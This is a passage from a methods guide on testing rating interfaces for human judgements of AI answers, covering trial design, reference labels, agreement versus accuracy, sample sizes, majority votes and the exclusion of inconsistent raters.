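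Part of the dispute is about whether raters have a preference before they are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* acknowledges that people form some preferences on the spot, and in those cases any wording may help create the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept a related point, that raters' judgements are more like survey answers than measurements of a stable preference.

When models disagree about a fact, designers can in practice check raters' verdicts against reference labels. If training raters to look for a toxin makes their verdicts more accurate, the training has improved measurement. No such check exists for a conflict over values. A designer who asks "Which answer better protects the user?" has already decided that protection matters more than waste or personal choice. It is safer to ask half of the raters a neutral question and the other half the narrower one,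 then report both results with the wording of each question.

### Matching the format to the dispute

No study here compared all these formats across different kinds of dispute, so the following matches are a matter of judgement.

For a *factual* dispute, it is best to ask raters which answer is correct and to let them choose "both wrong" or "cannot tell". Asking how strongly they prefer an answer adds little, because the strength of their preference has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Raters should also highlight the passage that decided their choice. In the rice example, a rater who picks Model B and highlights "Throw it out" may simply be cautious, while one who highlights the sentence about the toxin has found the decisive difference.

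A dispute over *values* needs an answer format that records how raters divide. If two models agree on the risk from the rice but give different advice, a graded preference shows how strongly people favour each answer, and a response set shows whether they could accept the other. People might split 52 to 48 over which advice they prefer even though 90% find both acceptable. Tick boxes for reasons such as "risk of illness" and "food waste" would help explain the split. The designer should publish the full counts.

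When a dispute is *underspecified* and nobody can settle the missing assumption first, the rater should be able to mark every answer that is right under a reasonable reading and say which reading each one depends on. For rice left in a cooker, the rater could tick both "safe if the cooker stayed on keep-warm" and "unsafe if it was off", which is more useful to the user than either model's answer.

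## Testing the method before relying on it

Even if each part of an interface is sensible, people using it can reach worse verdicts than they would from the full text. Only a test on people, with the summariser and the kind of question it will be used for, can show whether this happens. The retention audit should come first, because it can identify a bad summariser without raters.

### Setting up the trial

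A basic trial compares people who read the full answers with people who see the short choice:

1. Collect questions on which two models conflict and for which there is a reference label.
2. For each question, record whether the short choice keeps the decisive difference and whether any AI help is right.
3. Assign raters at random to the full text or the short choice, and give both groups the same items.
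4. Show each answer on the left to half of the raters and on the right to the other half.
5. Repeat a few items later in the session, some with the sides swapped and some unchanged.
6. Before looking at the results, write down which raters to exclude and which comparison will decide the outcome.
7. Compare the two groups on all items, then separately on the items where the summary or the AI help was right and those where it was wrong.

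If people aren't randomly assigned to screens, something other than the screen may explain a difference between groups. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, with and without AI help. They describe their comparisons between kinds of help as observational, so despite the study's size, it doesn't show that the kind of help caused the differences.

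Alternatively, every rater can use both screens in a random order, as in the test of DxHF by Shi and colleagues. This cancels out differences in skill between raters, but what they learn on one screen may carry over to the other. Each rater should judge different items on the two screens.

The data from Shi, Christ and colleagues also show why the last step matters. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. This help barely changed the overall accuracy of the group's majority verdicts, which was 61.7%, compared with 62.5% without help. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items it got right.

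Shi, Christ and colleagues sorted the items by Sonnet's separate answers, which could differ from the candidates on the screen. A designer should save exactly what each rater saw and sort the results by that.

When a summariser is good, a random sample contains few of its failures. If 80% of short choices keep the decisive difference, a random set of 100 items contains only about 20 that lose it, which is too few to measure accuracy on them. The designer can instead include 50 items of each kind, then estimate overall accuracy by giving a weight of 0.8 to accuracy on the items that keep the difference and 0.2 to accuracy on those that lose it. The trial should also include practised raters, because a screen that helps newcomers may not help people who know the task.

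### Where the reference labels come from

The easiest way to be sure of the right verdict is to plant an error. The designer takes an answer that a reliable source supports and makes a copy with one fact changed. In Model B's rice answer, "does not destroy a toxin" could become "also destroys any toxin". Raters then compare the original with the altered copy, and the designer knows which is better.

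Planted errors can be too easy to spot, like the stray words about squirrels in the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues. They also cover only the mistakes the designer thought of. It helps to copy errors that models have actually made and to ask someone who hasn't seen the original whether the altered passage stands out.

Experts can label real conflicts, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and came from experts or curated answer keys. Even 10% of wrong labels would hide part of a screen's effect. If raters' true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the measured accuracy is:

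*a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e*

With 10% wrong labels, true accuracies of 62% and 67% would appear as 59.6% and 63.6%. The gap shrinks from five points to four.

Many datasets contain a third kind of label, the verdicts of earlier raters, often combined by majority vote. Scoring a new screen against these labels is the weakest test because it is circular. Suppose the labels are wrong on 15 of 100 items. A rater who judged every item correctly would score 85%, while one who made only the same 15 mistakes would score 100%. The labels in the DxHF study were earlier raters' preferences, so some of its measured gain could come from greater conformity with those raters.

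The circularity is worse when earlier raters had AI help. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Five people judged each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

People often accepted the AI suggestions, which significantly changed the final labels. The models' measured performance rose significantly when the researchers scored them against these labels, which the models had influenced.

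The usual safeguards did not reveal this. Schroeder and colleagues included questions to check that people understood the task. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between groups. They had chosen check questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so people could pass them and still follow the AI on harder items. In the main dataset, people who were shown suggestions also felt more confident in their answers, although they worked no faster.

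The best test set probably combines a large set of planted errors with a smaller set of real conflicts that experts have labelled without seeing any AI verdict. If a screen helps only with the planted errors, raters may be noticing the alterations instead of judging the answers. For conflicts over values, a trial can measure time, consistency and the spread of opinion, but not accuracy.

### What to measure

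| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts |
| Median time | The middle value when the times are in order |
| Correct verdicts per hour | Correct verdicts ÷ total hours worked |
| Cohen's kappa | (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance |
| Repeat consistency | Repeated items with the same verdict ÷ all repeated items |
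| Calibration | The gap between raters' stated confidence and their accuracy |

If raters can answer "cannot tell", the designer should report the share of abstentions as well as accuracy. A screen can make the remaining verdicts look more accurate just by leading people to abstain on hard items.

The median is a better guide than the average to how long a typical judgement takes, because one rater's long break can distort the average. Both screens must ask the same questions for the times to be comparable. Schroeder and colleagues asked people with AI help to rate the suggestions as well, which may explain why those people took longer.

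Correct verdicts per hour combines speed and accuracy, but fast guessing can score well on it. Someone who guesses at random every two seconds would average 900 correct verdicts an hour on questions with two options. The measure is useful only after the designer has set a minimum accuracy.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. For three or more, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends Fleiss' kappa if everyone judges every item, and Krippendorff's alpha if they don't.

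To measure calibration, the designer asks for confidence as a percentage and sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence. If people are right 65% of the time when they say they are 80% sure, the gap in that group is 15 points. The *expected calibration error* averages these gaps, with each group weighted by its number of verdicts:

*ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|*

Here *n_g* is the number of verdicts in group *g* and *n* is the total. Raters can have a low calibration error even if their confidence doesn't help identify their mistakes. For example, a rater who always says "65%" and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but is equally confident in their right and wrong verdicts. A designer who wants to send doubtful items to more raters also needs to check that people are less accurate when they say they are unsure.

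### How a slanted summary can raise agreement

An invented example shows why agreement between raters can't replace accuracy. Models A and B are each right on half of the items. Raters who read the full text have a 65% chance of being right on each item, and their errors are independent. Raters who see a slanted summary follow its slant 85% of the time.

| What raters see | Accuracy | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
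|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 65% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| Summary that favours A on half of the items and B on the other half, and is right on 60% | 57% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Summary that always favours A | 50% | 74.5% | 0 |

Two raters who read the full text agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 54.5% of cases (0.65² + 0.35²). With a slanted summary, they agree when both follow the slant or both resist it, which happens in 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). Agreement is therefore 20 percentage points higher in the second row, even though accuracy is eight percentage points lower.

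Kappa reveals the slant only in the last row, where every summary favours Model A. Raters there choose A so often that chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, and kappa drops to zero. When the slant changes from item to item, the agreement it causes counts as real agreement and kappa rises from 0.09 to 0.49, so a designer who looked only at kappa would choose the slanted summary.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts a case in which people agreed but classified programmes poorly. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting people to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

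### How many judgements a trial needs

Small improvements take large trials to detect. Suppose raters are right 62% of the time with the full text and 67% with the short choice. The usual approximation for the number of independent judgements in each group is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p₁* = 0.62 and *p₂* = 0.67, the bracket is 0.2356 + 0.2211 = 0.4567, and *n* is about 1,430 judgements per group. Halving the gap to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple *n*. If 10% of the reference labels were wrong at random, the trial would need about 2,320 judgements per group to detect the five-point gap.

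The DxHF study collected 800 judgements per interface. If the judgements were independent, a trial of that size would detect a true gap of 4.7 points only about half the time. The study compared each person's judgements across interfaces, which may have made it more sensitive, but its result still needs repeating.

Judgements are rarely independent, because most raters judge several items. A careless person adds ten careless verdicts, which tell the designer less than one verdict from each of ten people. A common correction multiplies the sample by:

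*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per rater and *ρ* is the correlation between the same rater's results on different items. With ten items per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. The trial then needs about 2,080 judgements per group, or 208 people instead of 143.

Ignoring which ratings came from the same people can make a weak result look significant. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two AI models using real human ratings. In one dataset, the same group of people had rated every comment in a batch of 20. The simulation needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy when it ignored these batches, and 2,500 when it accounted for them. Datasets often omit the identifiers this analysis needs, so a designer should save an anonymous code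 for every rater.

### A better screen or more raters

A designer with more money can improve the screen or ask more people to judge each item. If three raters are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, their majority is right with probability:

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

Raters in the DxHF study were 61.6% accurate on the plain screen and 66.3% accurate with DxHF. If three independent raters were each 61.6% accurate, their majority vote would be right about 67.1% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater using DxHF. A test of a new screen therefore needs to compare it with several raters on the old screen, because adding raters might achieve the same gain.

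In this case, one judgement with DxHF takes less time than three plain judgements. If a plain judgement takes *t* seconds, three take 3*t* and one with DxHF takes *t* + 18, so DxHF is faster whenever *t* is more than nine seconds. Plain judgements almost certainly took longer than that, because the researchers excluded people who spent less than ten seconds per response. At 60 seconds per plain judgement, for example, DxHF would need 78 seconds per item and three plain judgements would need 180. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the interface and running the language models behind it.

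Someone who needs as many labels as possible might still prefer one rater on the plain screen. If each plain judgement took 60 seconds, that rater would give about 37 correct labels an hour, compared with 31 for a rater using DxHF. DxHF would produce more only if a plain judgement took nearly four minutes. However, a larger share of the labels from the plain screen would be wrong.

All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that raters are 83.2% accurate on half of the items, which are easy, and 40% accurate on the other half, which are misleading. Average accuracy is still 61.6%, but a majority vote of three raters is now only 63.8% accurate, which is less than one rater with DxHF. With a very large crowd, accuracy would fall towards 50%, because the majority would be right on nearly every easy item and wrong on nearly every misleading one.

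The short choice can cause raters to make the same errors, because they all read the same summary. In the example where the slant varied between items, adding a second and third rater would raise accuracy from 57% to only 58.8%, compared with 65% to 71.8% with the full text. AI help can have a similar effect. Shi, Christ and colleagues found that when raters had AI help, their errors overlapped more with the model's.

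The formula gives only a best case for the gain from a majority vote, so a trial should measure the actual gain by collecting at least three judgements per item on each screen for some of the items. Whether extra raters are a good alternative depends on that measured gain.

### More items or more raters per item

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes research at Google on how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. The researchers ran simulations based on datasets of human ratings, mostly about subjective matters such as toxicity. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500, and checked which combinations could reliably distinguish two models.

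In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that capturing how people disagree often took more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five. The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. Adding items generally helped more when checking how often a model matches the majority vote, while adding raters helped more when comparing a model with the full range of opinion. With a suitable division, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure.

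Other results differ on how many raters each item needs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, a related paper first released in 2024, found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), however, found that one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. In the later simulations by Pandita, Welty and colleagues, the best number of raters for measuring accuracy was one in the toxicity dataset, 40 in a set of chatbot conversations and 100 in a third dataset.

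These studies mostly concern a different problem from testing a screen. In the Google simulations, the raters' own answers serve as the standard, so more raters per item also make the standard steadier. A trial with planted errors already has its standard. The uncertainty in the measured difference between two screens then depends roughly on:

*V_items / N + V_judgements / (N × K)*

*N* is the number of items and *K* the number of raters per item. *V_items* is how much the screen's effect varies between items, and *V_judgements* is how much verdicts on the same item vary. With a fixed budget, *N × K* stays the same, so only the *V_items* term can change, and it shrinks as items are added. The DxHF study instead used ten pairs, with 80 judgements of each pair per interface.

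A designer should therefore spread most of the budget over many items. But good reference labels may be scarce, and a team that plans to use majority votes has to test those votes by having several raters judge the same item.

When raters give scores and the aim is a steady average, a pilot can show how many are necessary. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests AI drawings, uses the Spearman–Brown formula. If two raters' scores for the same drawing correlate at *ρ₁*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

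*ρₖ = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]*

High reliability means that another group of raters would probably give similar scores. With a correlation of 0.39 between raters, five raters are enough to reach a reliability of 0.75. The researchers used the low end of their pilot's estimates in case the pilot had overstated agreement by chance. On those estimates, they needed 12 raters for creativity and eight for how recognisable a drawing was, so they collected 12 ratings for each question.

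### Removing inconsistent raters

Repeated items can identify people whose verdicts change for no apparent reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They say a reliable estimate of one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At those rates, each rater would have to judge roughly 190 to 400 items. Repeats in a ten-item crowd task can therefore measure the consistency of the whole group, but not of each person.

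Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of someone's consistency. If their true consistency is 80%, chance could easily produce a score between about 60% and 95%. Excluding everyone who scores below 75% would remove many people who are no less consistent than the rest.

Some inconsistencies are too large to be chance. In one dataset, a user said "Hello" and the AI offered to help. The same person rated that reply on three occasions, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, two similar requests asked for help with dangerous changes to a nuclear reactor, and one rater gave them harm scores of 100 and 0.

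Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of leaving out inconsistent raters. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. According to the paper, leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

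The headline figure of 18.6% may combine two comparisons described in the appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from all raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Compared with the labels from all raters, 17 labels changed with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure does combine them, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of labels.

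The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts, rather than having people score the same items more than once. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy problems from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent. The study has no independent reference label for harm, so it shows that filtering changes the labels but not that it improves them.

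Consistency doesn't prove accuracy. A rater who believes that reheating makes rice safe will give the same wrong verdict every time. For factual disputes, it is better to exclude raters who fail clear items with known answers, using a rule set in advance, and to report the results with and without them. If the interface looks better only after the exclusions, the evidence for it is weak.

### Testing the effect on a trained model

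When the verdicts will be used to train a model, the trial can also test how the screen design affects that model. The designer trains one copy on labels from the old screen and another on labels from the new one, then compares how often each answers fresh questions correctly. Both sets of labels should cost the same to collect, and the designer should repeat the training several times because results can vary between runs.

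This would show whether a gain in label accuracy carries over to the trained model. Random errors partly cancel out when a model learns from many labels. If errors are random and accuracy is *a*, the value of each label is roughly proportional to (2*a* − 1)². A label at 66.3% accuracy is worth about two at 61.6%. On that estimate, using DxHF to collect training labels would be worth the extra judging time whenever a plain judgement takes more than 18 seconds.

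A consistent bias doesn't average out as more labels are collected. If every summary makes confident answers look better, the model can learn to sound confident, and more labels will reinforce this. Training could therefore reveal a small bias that was hard to see in individual verdicts. The test questions need labels based on planted errors or expert judgement, since raters using the same biased interface would approve of what the model had learned.

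Tests that involve training a model are expensive, and a result for one model and training method may not hold for another. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a trained reward model. A team that only needs labels can skip these tests.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises but accuracy does not | A slanted summary or shared AI help | Rewrite the options neutrally and retest on planted errors |
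| Accuracy improves only where the AI help is right | Raters copy the AI | Hide the AI's verdict and compare results where it is wrong |
| The screen does better against earlier raters' labels but not on planted errors | Circular reference labels | Ask experts to label a sample without AI help |
| Verdicts change more often when the sides swap than on plain repeats | Position affects the choice | Compare the results for each left-right order |
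| One model wins far more often than the reference labels predict | Loaded wording, or a style that raters favour | Remove style cues and match the options in length |
| A majority of three is hardly better than one rater | Raters share the same errors | Read the short choices for items that most people got wrong |
| Raters choose the right answer but highlight an irrelevant passage | Guessing, or a general preference for caution | Ask for a reason and test similar items where the cautious answer is wrong |
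| Nobody chooses "cannot tell" | Unclear instructions, or fear of losing pay | Add items that nobody could decide from the screen |
| Judgements become much faster and accuracy falls | Raters stop reading | Add easy items with known answers and look at the shortest times |
| The average improves because of one or two items | Too few items | Recalculate without each item in turn, then test new ones |
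| The benefit disappears in a later round | Practice, or a lucky first result | Repeat the random assignment with experienced raters |
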